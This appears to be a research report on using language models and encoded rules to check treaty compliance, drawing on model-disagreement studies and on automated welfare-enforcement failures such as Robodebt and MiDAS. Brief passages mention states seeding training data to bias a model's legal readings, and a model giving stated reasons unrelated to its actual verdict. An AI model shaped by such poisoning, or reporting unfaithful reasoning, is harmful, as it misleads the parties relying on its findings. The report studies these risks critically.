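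These figures need some care, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement. Suppose each judge independently departs from a common answer with probability e. The chance that the five are not unanimous is

1 − (1 − e)⁵ − e⁵.

If each judge departed from the common answer only 13 per cent of the time (e = 13 per cent), the judges would disagree in half of the scenarios. But for them to disagree in 85 per cent of scenarios, each judge would have to depart from the common answer about a third of the time, which would be poor performance.

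The rules were also a hard test for the models. When a chatbot fixes a user's spreadsheet formula, it is unclear whether the response "indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit", or whether the rule should apply at all. A well-drafted treaty would limit its rules to particular activities, and models would probably disagree less about it. But treaties do contain terms as loose as these, and the parties will often disagree about exactly those terms.

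The team also tested how the models read rules without guidance. They compared each model's ordinary answers with the narrow and broad readings in scenarios where the two gave opposite results. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, although most of them leaned towards narrow readings for a few rules. Leaving out guidance can therefore affect the results. In a treaty, a model that read a ban broadly would find more violations, while one that read an exemption broadly, such as the one for scientific whaling, would find fewer.

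Testing only one model can make a rule look clear when models disagree about how to apply it. The team had a single Qwen model apply each rule under different reading instructions. For the equality rule, the instructions made almost no difference, and its maximum entropy was 0.029, the lowest maximum of the 56 rules. Yet this was one of the two rules on which the five models disagreed most.

### Telling the models how to read

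As a first remedy, He and colleagues told every judge to use the same interpretive strategy. They wrote 12 strategies based on American approaches to reading statutes. "Narrow" resembles textualism, which keeps close to the words, and "Broad" resembles purposivism, which follows the law's aim. The other ten came from more specific conventions, such as not adding a case that the text omits. The team applied all 12 to the five rules the judges had disagreed on most, using all 5,000 scenarios.

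Average entropy was highest or nearly the highest without a strategy for all five rules, so guidance usually helped, though how much depended on the rule. The researchers also calculated each strategy's net effect, which is the disagreement it removed minus the new disagreement it created in scenarios where the judges had agreed. Most strategies had a positive net effect for a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one of the 12 did for the rule about humanity's benefit.

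Limiting the permitted readings can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot because it leaves fewer readings to choose from. If nine of ten readings lead to yes and one leads to no, the entropy is 0.47 bits. Restricting the judges to two readings, one of each kind, raises it to 1 bit. Their results for the rule about humanity's benefit also show that guidance can make disagreement worse.

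For a treaty, the guidance would have to come from the Vienna Convention, whose method is neither "Narrow" nor "Broad". Telling an inspector to read narrowly might make its verdicts more consistent by leaving out half of what Article 31 requires.

### Rewriting the rule until the readings agree

The second remedy was to change the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged them under each of the 12 strategies. In one version, the small model wrote ten candidates a round and the software kept whichever had the lowest entropy. In the other, the small model learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

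0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance),

where edit distance measures how many characters the rewriting changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team used the five rules whose verdicts depended most on the strategy, and tested the results on the 5,000 scenarios that they had held back.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
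| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation, family and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
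| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The reductions are large, but the first three rules lost their duty to act and now impose only a duty to refrain. A chatbot response that fixes a spreadsheet might fail the original torture rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it easily passes the new rule because it doesn't promote torture either. The new rules are easier to judge partly because most responses comply by default. (The paper's discussion describes the change to the torture rule in reverse, but its list of rules shows this direction.) The equivalent in an arms treaty would be to replace "each party shall work to prevent the spread of these weapons" with "no party shall spread these weapons".

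Low entropy is also a poor goal by itself, because the rule "every response complies" would reduce entropy to zero. The reward for small edits discourages such rewrites, but it does not measure changes in meaning, and replacing "must" with "must not" adds only four characters.

He and colleagues therefore asked seven people whether each new wording had substantially changed the rule's meaning. Most thought the versions in the table had mostly preserved the meaning. The simpler method, which only prompted the small model for candidates, failed this check. It had turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour.

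The paper acknowledges that consistency does not guarantee agreement with the people who wrote the rule. Treaty parties could use the method to generate drafts and then accept or reject them, but a majority of seven readers could not consent on their behalf. The refinement test also used one model with 12 strategies, not the five different models, so it does not show whether rival states with different models would agree about the new wording.

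### Asking what words ordinarily mean

Courts face a similar problem with the ordinary meaning of words, which is also where Article 31 begins. In an American insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He reasoned that models learn from writing as varied as novels and internet comments, so they might show how people ordinarily use a word.

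Purushothama and colleagues tested this idea on their 138 insurance disputes. An earlier study had collected answers from more than 1,300 American speakers of English, about 30 for each dispute. Purushothama's team put the same disputes to 15 models, mostly small ones, with GPT-4 the strongest, and asked each question in nine ways. They might ask whether John is covered, whether he is not covered, or whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement that he is covered. They also reversed the order of the answer options.

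The 15 models and 138 disputes gave 2,070 combinations, and the model's verdict was the same under all nine wordings in only nine of them. Three models gave the same verdict for every dispute when asked the basic question, which suggests that their verdicts did not depend on the facts. The larger Llama model's share of "covered" verdicts changed by 46 percentage points when it was asked whether it agreed that John was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was covered.

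The nine-way test is strict, and GPT-4 was more consistent than the headline figure suggests. It gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the wordings would also confuse people, such as asking whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. Even so, anyone with a stake in the result could try several wordings and report the one that gave the answer they wanted, which the paper calls prompt shopping.

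Matching human readers is a separate problem. GPT-4 matched the majority 83 per cent of the time with the best wording and a cut-off that the researchers fitted to the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor, and her policy covered water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought she was covered.

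Purushothama and colleagues consider one wrong answer in six too many for a court. They also cite a more optimistic study by Martínez, where GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 per cent of questions from real American cases. Martínez concluded that models can track popular understanding at least as well as courts. Both views fit the figures, because judges also depart from ordinary usage. But the comparison with judges is less useful for a treaty, where the relevant readers are the governments that signed it.

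These results are already somewhat dated. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up by Petersen and others found that GPT-5 with reasoning is fairly robust to changes of wording, but its answers still track human judgements poorly. A test for consistency would not reveal this mismatch with human judgements.

### GPT-5 and the federal judges

Other research makes models look far more reliable than people. In an earlier experiment, 31 American federal judges each decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant, which had influenced the judges, did not. Law students had behaved much like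 GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a judge, without success.

Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a case about a car accident in which a passenger, a friend of the driver, was hurt. The legal issue was choice of law, meaning which state's law should govern the claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem.

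A decision counted as correct if it applied the law of the state that the choice-of-law doctrine required. American courts that use a fixed rule usually look to the place of the accident, and those that use a standard ask which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. Each decision could therefore be scored against an answer worked out in advance. The score does not measure whether the outcome was fair or the doctrine was good.

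The judges' score is low enough to raise questions about the scoring, since tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent if only two states' laws were in contention. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, says that the judges made occasional factual and legal errors. Some judges may also have read the standard differently from the designers. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

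Given this result, a model like GPT-5 can probably apply a treaty to clear facts more reliably than a tired official if, as in the accident case, the treaty defines its terms and states which provision prevails. The result is much weaker evidence about clauses whose meaning is disputed, because no one could write the scoring key without taking a side.

### Unstable, rigid or both

One line of research finds that models change their answers over trivial differences, while the other finds that they apply the law without error. These results seem to conflict partly because the two lines tested different generations of model. They also tested different things, as the table shows.

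| What the researchers changed | What happened | The danger in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | Older models often changed their verdicts, while GPT-5 with reasoning was steadier | A party looks for wording that produces the verdict it wants |
| The model | Five open models often disagreed about the same rule and facts | Each state's inspector reaches a different verdict |
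| Sympathy for the parties | GPT-4o and GPT-5 ignored it | The inspector applies the words even when the result defeats their purpose |

A system can have all three problems. It might give the same reading however the question is phrased, disagree with a rival's model, and still apply the text so literally that the result is absurd.

Newer models have probably reduced the first problem more than the second. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on 158,388 pieces of advice from five frontier systems. The systems advised on whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other side would receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 per cent of the time. The test measured advice rather than the reading of a text, but it shows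 that two models can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. If the United States relied on one and China on the other, the two governments would have no agreed result, even though each model's findings were consistent.

Whether rigidity is a fault depends on who is using the system. In his lecture, Posner pointed out that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes the GPT-4o study's argument that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome.

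Rival states that fear a biased inspector might welcome one that ignores sympathy for either side. They would still object if it applied rules too literally, for example by reading Hart's ban on vehicles in a park as requiring the removal of a truck displayed as a war memorial. The experiments varied sympathy, which was legally irrelevant, so they don't show whether a model can recognise the rare case in which a rule's purpose should affect its interpretation.

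Asking the model for reasons helps only partly. Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not have produced its decision. A log of the model's reasoning, like the encrypted one in Rowstron's design, could therefore contain a sound legal argument for a verdict that depended on the order of the answers in the prompt.

### Tardigrades and the Outer Space Treaty

A single treaty question can have many readings that aren't obvious at first, as a crash on the Moon shows. In April 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed there carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years dried out. An American foundation had put them on board. Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination".

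If a model is given Article IX and the facts of the crash and asked whether Israel broke the treaty, it has to settle at least three points before it can answer yes or no.

- **Harmful to what?** The word could refer to scientific research on the Moon, to other states' activities there, or to the lunar environment for its own sake. A few thousand dried animals might spoil a search for traces of organic material without affecting anything else.
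- **Whether dormant life contaminates.** Tardigrades cannot feed or reproduce without water. They are still living things from Earth in a place that had none.
- **Whose activity it was.** Under Article VI, states are responsible for what their private bodies do in space. The lander was Israeli, but the animals came from an American foundation and the rocket took off from Florida.

A model might confidently answer the whole question while mentioning only one of these points. If it answered yes because any life from Earth is contamination, it would be adopting a strict reading that could also affect future crewed missions, since people carry trillions of microbes. The treaty also has five equally authentic texts, in English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese, so a model given only the English text would skip a comparison that Article 33 may require. Unless the parties have settled these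 points elsewhere, a faithful inspector should return "undetermined" and list them, an answer that a test accepting only yes or no would penalise.

In *Large Language Models and International Law*, the American international lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tried using models to identify customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation, and to draft treaties, including a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. They found that models could help lawyers gather material and produce drafts much faster, and could suggest treaty language that nobody had considered. The models could also lead lawyers to wrong or ambiguous conclusions if they weren't carefully prompted and checked.

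Their most serious concern is that people will come to treat a model's answer as a correct statement of international law. States would then have a reason to fill the training data with their own views. Because a model learns from whatever text is plentiful, a government that publishes a great deal in English could shift the model's interpretation of a treaty without persuading any other party.

### When a model settles what the parties left open

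*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as what happens when a model faces a term with several legitimate readings and picks one. The phrase also covers vague terms. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district had to comply with a 2023 law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it asked ChatGPT about the books instead of reviewing them by hand. The Bible is a borderline case under such a rule, but a yes or no from the model hides that there was anything to discuss.

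People also routinely choose between readings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that models differ in three ways. Models cost little to run and are always available, so one model's tendency toward a particular reading can affect a vast number of cases. Users tend to treat the output as a final answer rather than one opinion among several. And a court or agency usually has a known procedure and an identifiable author whom others can challenge, while a model has neither.

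More detailed instructions help up to a point. The paper discusses an example in which OpenAI had a model use a rubric to grade ChatGPT's answers for political bias. The rubric described what to look for but relied on terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people of different political views understand differently. Even if the rubric had defined these terms, the model would still have had to decide borderline cases.

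The risk is greatest for terms that diplomats left open on purpose, as in Resolution 242. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that giving such a term a single meaning can break up the coalition that depended on its ambiguity.

He and colleagues treat disagreement between models mainly as inconsistency to reduce, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the rule leaves a moral choice to whoever applies it, and that reasonable people would choose differently. They think it could be worse if all the models agreed, because users would then see no sign that there had been a choice. Reducing inconsistency makes sense in many ordinary cases, where a rule is merely badly drafted and nobody benefits from the confusion. But He and colleagues' method cannot distinguish those cases from the ones in which the drafters meant to leave the question open.

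Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, even where a right answer exists. Suppose a clause has two possible readings, equally likely at the outset, and each of five models picks the right one 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are

0.8⁵ : 0.2⁵ = 1,024 : 1.

If the models all learned from the same texts and always make the same mistakes, five answers provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are 4 to 1. The odds for real models fall somewhere in between, and may well be closer to 4 to 1 when the companies that make them train on much the same parts of the internet.

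Where the parties never agreed on a reading, as in the dispute over armed drones and the INF Treaty, there is no right answer for the models to find. A model trained on more American than Russian commentary might consistently define a "missile" as something that makes a one-way trip. Rewording the question would not change its verdict, and other models with similar training might give the same one, but it would still be the American reading. Showing that Russia shared that reading would require a document or a pattern of conduct in which Russia had accepted it.

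Inconsistent verdicts can at least help identify borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it to the policy's writers. A treaty inspector could likewise return "undetermined" when verdicts differ and pass the disputed wording to the parties.

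This method depends on the model giving inconsistent answers where the text is unclear. An older model might be inconsistent too often, as GPT-4 sometimes was when a question contained a "not". A model as consistent as GPT-5 might almost always give the same answer, even about a term that the negotiators deliberately left open, and the system would then treat that reading as settled. The parties can prevent this by marking such terms as open predicates before the model receives any evidence.

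## What happened when faulty encodings were enforced

Government agencies have already enforced faulty encodings on a large scale, mostly in welfare. Courts and inquiries have since worked out what went wrong, so these cases are the best available evidence of how an automated inspector might fail. The same errors could easily occur when a treaty is encoded, although states, unlike welfare claimants, can withdraw from the rules and have more power to fight a wrong verdict.

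### A year's pay divided by 26

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and aimed to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid them over a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

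Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Dividing her annual pay by 26 gives an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

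Suppose a man earns the same A$26,000 while on benefit, hides it, and has neither work nor benefit in the other half of the year. He was entitled to no benefit and owes A$6,500, but the system claims A$5,850 from him too. Both people have the same yearly income and reported the same fortnightly income, so no calculation from those figures could show which of them hid earnings.

If y₁ to y₂₆ are a person's incomes in the 26 fortnights, the Act required the separate values, and the system replaced each of them with

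(y₁ + y₂ + … + y₂₆)/26.

The replacement is exact only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have earnings that steady.

The tax data could still properly be used to flag claims for checking. BTW Media reports that the department had compared benefit claims with tax records well before 2015 and that a mismatch was a reason to look for payslips or bank records. In this report's terms, a mismatch should have returned "undetermined". Staff had sometimes averaged income before Robodebt, but the official inquiry found that they did so "relatively seldom", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. In those cases, the recipient had usually agreed, and other information suggested that the average was reliable.

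Robodebt made averaging the default. From 2016, letters directed people to a website to enter their past pay, which might mean finding payslips from five years earlier. If they did not supply the information, the system could use the average. Joel Townsend, a lawyer at Monash University, told LSJ that this moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. The effect was much like that of negation as failure in a logic program, because the system treated a missing payslip as support for a debt.

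By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the aim was to start as many debt cases in a week as the department usually did in a year. It also reported that 526,000 people received debt notices. Some borrowed money or drew on their retirement savings to pay. The inquiry found that the debts had contributed to the suicides of two young men and was confident that there had been other such tragedies.

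### Why Robodebt lasted until 2019

The government had been warned before the scheme began. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. In early 2015, briefs to two ministers mentioned that the law might need to change. LSJ recounts that the proposal sent to Cabinet omitted both the legal problem and the plan to use averages to decide what people were entitled to.

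Later warnings didn't stop the scheme either. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, found the averaging method unlawful. The departments had no system for learning from such decisions and effectively ignored them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme in 2017 but did not address its legality, partly because officials had misled the investigation. The Ombudsman's report led to clearer letters and more help for recipients, but the department kept dividing income by 26, and the government could cite the Ombudsman's work to defend the scheme.

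A court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, finally stopped the averaging. In November 2019 the government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not lawfully establish her debt, and it soon stopped relying on averages alone for anyone. Because the government conceded, no judge had to rule on the whole scheme after a contested trial.

In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to refund more than A$720 million on about 430,000 debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation and costs. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement with another A$475 million in compensation, according to BTW Media. Ministers had expected the scheme to recover over A$1 billion. The refunds returned money the government had collected, and compensation and costs from the two settlements added A$587 million, not counting the cost of running the scheme and of the inquiries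 into it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the Act. One of its 57 recommendations was that agencies should publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Work on a general framework for such decisions was still under way in March 2026.

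The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency, which published its findings in March 2026. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials in the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 proposal for Cabinet. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* identifies him as a general manager at the Department of Human Services. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the remaining four. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

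Both findings concern what officials told other officials about the scheme, not the software. A treaty inspector that reports only verdicts would make this kind of concealment easier. The accused state would know it had failed, as recipients knew they had a debt, but it might not know how the result was calculated.

### Cancellations after the law had changed

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. People who fail repeatedly can have their benefit cancelled. At first the law required cancellation at that point, and the software carried it out automatically.

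In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel, so that they could take a person's circumstances into account. In effect, it replaced

```
IF   the person has reached the cancellation stage
THEN cancel
```

with

```
IF   the person has reached the cancellation stage
AND  an official decides that cancellation is appropriate
THEN cancel
```

Nobody made the same change to the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that the system had cancelled the benefits of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 without anyone exercising the discretion. These people had very little other income, and each was owed a decision that nobody made, though some might have lost their benefit anyway. The department had paused the cancellations by the time the Ombudsman reported.

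The encoding had been accurate when it was written, as a test for Costa Rican boats would have been in 1858. Parliament's amendment had a date, however, whereas nobody could have predicted when the meaning of "comercio" would shift. Treaty parties can avoid this error by agreeing that no amendment takes effect until they have checked the criteria against it, although a party that dislikes an amendment could then delay it by holding up the check.

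### Two pay days in one month

Universal Credit is a British benefit that falls as a person's earnings rise. The regulations base a person's earnings for each monthly assessment period on the pay they received in that period. The software takes the pay figures from tax records automatically.

This goes wrong for some people whose monthly pay day is close to the end of their assessment period. If pay day falls on a weekend, the employer pays early, so one period may contain two months' pay and the next none. Many working parents can earn a set amount each month before their benefit is reduced, but they cannot use this allowance in the month without pay or carry it over.

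In 2020 the allowance was £292 a month for a parent who also received help with housing costs, and each pound above it reduced the benefit by 63p. For a mother paid £1,000 a month, the reduction over two ordinary months is

2 × 0.63 × (1,000 − 292) ≈ £892.

If both payments fall in the same period, it is

0.63 × (2,000 − 292) ≈ £1,076.

She loses £184 because of a weekend, if her benefit is large enough to cover the bigger reduction. Her income also varies sharply from month to month, which makes it hard to budget for rent.

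Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers challenged the calculation in court. In 2019 the lower court ruled that the department had misread the regulations. In *Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that the department had read them correctly, but that the minister had acted irrationally by not making an exception for such a predictable problem. The department had argued that changing the automated system would be complicated and expensive. In November 2020 the government amended the regulations so that officials could move one of the two payments to a different period.

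The two courts agreed that the result was wrong but attributed it to different mistakes. In a treaty, the kind of mistake would determine who could fix it. If the criterion misreads the clause, whoever maintains the criterion can correct it. But if the clause itself lacks an exception, only the parties can add one, and a party that benefits from the omission may refuse.

### Fraud without evidence of intent

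In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Under state law, fraud required an intentional false statement or concealment. A claimant who committed fraud had to repay the benefit and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. Employers reported wages quarterly, and the software could spread those wages evenly over the weeks. Robodebt later repeated this mistake by spreading income evenly over fortnights. If the records did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could find that they had committed fraud.

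A mismatch might be evidence of a false statement, but it might also come from an employer's typing error or from the averaging. Failing to answer the questionnaire is even weaker evidence, since people who never saw it could not answer it. Neither shows intent, which is as hard to measure as a laboratory's purpose in keeping a toxin.

MiDAS made about 40,000 findings of fraud without human involvement before the state stopped the practice in 2015. Michigan seized tax refunds and took money from wages, and some people went bankrupt. Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem, partly through a federal lawsuit. The state later reviewed the 40,000 findings and found that about 85 per cent were wrong. It also reviewed more than 20,000 findings in which a person had played some part, and found that about 44 per cent were wrong. Having a person in the process was therefore a poor safeguard,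 though the figures do not show how much the human reviewers helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a claim for damages.

The treaty counterpart would be a test that infers deliberate cheating from a gap in the records. States usually treat an accidental breach much less seriously than a deliberate one, and Cankaya's procedure for failed checks would require someone to tell them apart. An inspector should therefore report a disagreement between two records as a separate result and leave any finding about intent as an open predicate.

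### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Speed limits are far simpler than benefit rules, and about as simple as a law can be. Yet when Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues had 52 programmers write code to enforce them, the programs disagreed enormously. The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, as Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported. Each worked alone with the same data, which gave the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and the limit on each stretch of road.

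Students' programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. Some students were told to follow the letter of the law, others were told to follow its intent, and a third group received a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. Many who followed the letter found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the differences between programs but did not remove them.

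Much of the variation came from how the students counted offences. Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second, and the car stays above the limit for two minutes except for one reading in the middle. The driver gets 119 tickets if every reading above the limit is an offence, but only two if each unbroken stretch is. A program that ignores brief dips issues one ticket, and a program that tolerates an excess of 5 mph may issue none. The speed limit alone doesn't determine which count is right. A treaty rule about training runs or data-centre logs would raise the same question, and depending on the answer, a single lapse could count as thousands of violations.

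Witt and colleagues' copyright experiment compared code, but this one compared verdicts. It used students without legal training, so experienced teams might have agreed more often.

Even a correct reading of the speed limit can be too strict. On hilly roads, the car in the experiment exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to exactly that speed. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own code. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the programmers said no, though one said she would if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

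*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators set many limits on the assumption that officials will miss most minor breaches and forgive others. A machine that catches every breach removes that leniency, which makes the same rule harsher. Some red-light cameras allow for this with a grace period of a tenth or a fifth of a second.

Replacing human inspection with automated checking could similarly upset a treaty. If an honest operator accidentally breaks a logging rule in one record out of 10,000, an inspector who reads 50 records per visit will find a violation about once in 200 visits, while a machine that reads two million records a day will find about 200 every day.

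Hartzog and colleagues propose that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should keep human judgement, and some inefficiency, at another. For example, a machine could detect breaches while people decided which ones to punish. This makes sense for traffic police, but rival states would suspect each other of forgiving friends and punishing enemies. They would do better to agree in advance on which breaches to tolerate, as the negotiators of the 150-kiloton test limit did.

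### Whether adding a lawyer helps

A common remedy for faulty encodings is to have lawyers and programmers work together. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* (2024) by asking 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy statute into a tool that would tell people how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, working alone or in pairs. The other six each paired a computer scientist with a senior law student.

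Most of the tools gave incorrect advice, even those from the mixed teams, and they tended to overstate how strict the law was. The participants did not notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were more confident in their tools than the results justified. The two professions approached the statute differently, and the mixed teams had no good method for combining their approaches.

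The study suggests that a lawyer's presence is a poor substitute for checking what the finished tool does. It does not show that lawyers are useless, because it tested only small teams of students on a short task. It is also worrying that the tools were too harsh, as Robodebt and MiDAS were, because between rival states that would mean false accusations.

Escher and colleagues also mention a benefits system in Colorado that asked people applying for food assistance whether they were beggars. The word appeared nowhere in the law or the official guidance, so whoever added the question had created a new condition that people reading the law would not have known to look for.

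### Coding errors and policy choices

These failures had five main causes, each needing a different repair. A wrong reading means the encoder misunderstood the clause, and someone who understands it can correct the code. A wrong proxy means the evidence used cannot show whether the clause was breached, so the inspector needs better evidence. A missing exception may require the rule's drafters to amend the rule. An outdated rule requires a procedure for updating the software when the law changes. A shifted burden of proof means the system treats missing evidence as proof of a breach, when it should return "undetermined" until someone has the evidence.

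| Case | Legal test | Encoded test | Main cause | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income in each fortnight | Yearly income divided by 26 | Wrong proxy and shifted burden | Policy choice |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | After 2022, an official decides whether to cancel | Cancel automatically | Outdated rule | Failure to update the software |
| *Johnson* | Pay received in each monthly period | The same | Missing exception, according to the Court of Appeal | Policy choice in the regulations |
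| MiDAS | An intentional false statement or concealment | Mismatched records, often with no reply | Wrong proxy and shifted burden | Policy choice |
| Speed limits | Driving above the limit | Varied with each programmer | Different readings of what counts as one offence | Programmers' choices |

One can tell a coding error from a policy choice by describing in plain words what the program does and asking the people who commissioned it whether they wanted that. It is a policy choice if they did and a coding error if they did not, as with the GPT-4 program that measured a satellite's distance along the ground. Robodebt's averaging was clearly a policy choice. Officials had asked for yearly income to be divided by 26, and staff who handled cases manually in the scheme's first phase in 2015 could already use averages if they lacked better evidence. A programmer who checked the software against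 its specification would have found nothing wrong with the averaging.

The Targeted Compliance Framework's failure is closer to a coding error, since the software did something Parliament had decided against. But the programmers had implemented the earlier law correctly, and the fault lay with whoever should have told them about the new one. In the speed-limit experiment, the students may not have noticed that they were making policy choices.

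A policy choice of this kind can be legitimate if the right people make it openly. In 2026 Major League Baseball let players appeal an umpire's calls to an automated system that determines whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. The rulebook defines the zone as a solid space above home plate whose height depends on how the batter stands. The automated system uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, with its top and bottom set at fixed percentages of the batter's height. *Inside Baseball* (2026) describes the gap between the clear rule and its technological enforcement as deliberate, and notes that the algorithm's ruling is final.

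The automated zone therefore departs from the written rule, as Robodebt's calculation departed from the Act. But the league has authority over the rule, and it published the new measurements before the season so everyone could see the difference. The Department of Human Services had no authority to change the Act, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the averaging.

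## Testing the criteria before anyone relies on them

One well-chosen test case would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging. A welfare lawyer would have said that someone who worked for half a year and then honestly claimed benefits owed nothing, but the program would have billed them. The expected answers in a test have to come from people who know what the rule means, not from the software's specification, and these people should write them down before they see the program's output.

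Tax authorities already supply such answers. The IRS, the US tax authority, publishes test scenarios for each tax year and requires developers of tax software to complete the ones that apply to them. French officials keep their tests private, but Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) used them in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* to check Mlang, a program that translates the state's income tax software into modern programming languages. Mlang passed all 476 usable cases for 2018, which lawyers had written, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026).

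Comparing two programs takes less work, since nobody has to work out the correct answers. *Catala* (2021) describes how a team compared its encoding of French family benefits with the official online simulator and found no differences. The team also examined OpenFisca, another encoding of the same benefits, and found that it left out a rule. But a comparison won't reveal a mistake that both programs share.

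These checks rely on an administration's answers or on other programs. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* instead uses independent records of real outcomes to test encoded rules that determine which Korean firms count as small or medium-sized. A new treaty between rivals has neither an administration nor past outcomes, so the parties must supply the answers themselves.

### A procedure for two parties

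1. Each party writes half of the test cases. Every case describes some conduct and the evidence an inspector would have.
2. Each party labels all the cases "permitted" or "forbidden" before it sees the criterion or the other side's labels.
3. The parties exchange labels and measure how far they agree.
4. They run the criterion and compare its results with the labels they share.
5. They sort the errors by cause and revise the criterion.
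6. They try the revised criterion on new cases that its programmers have not seen.

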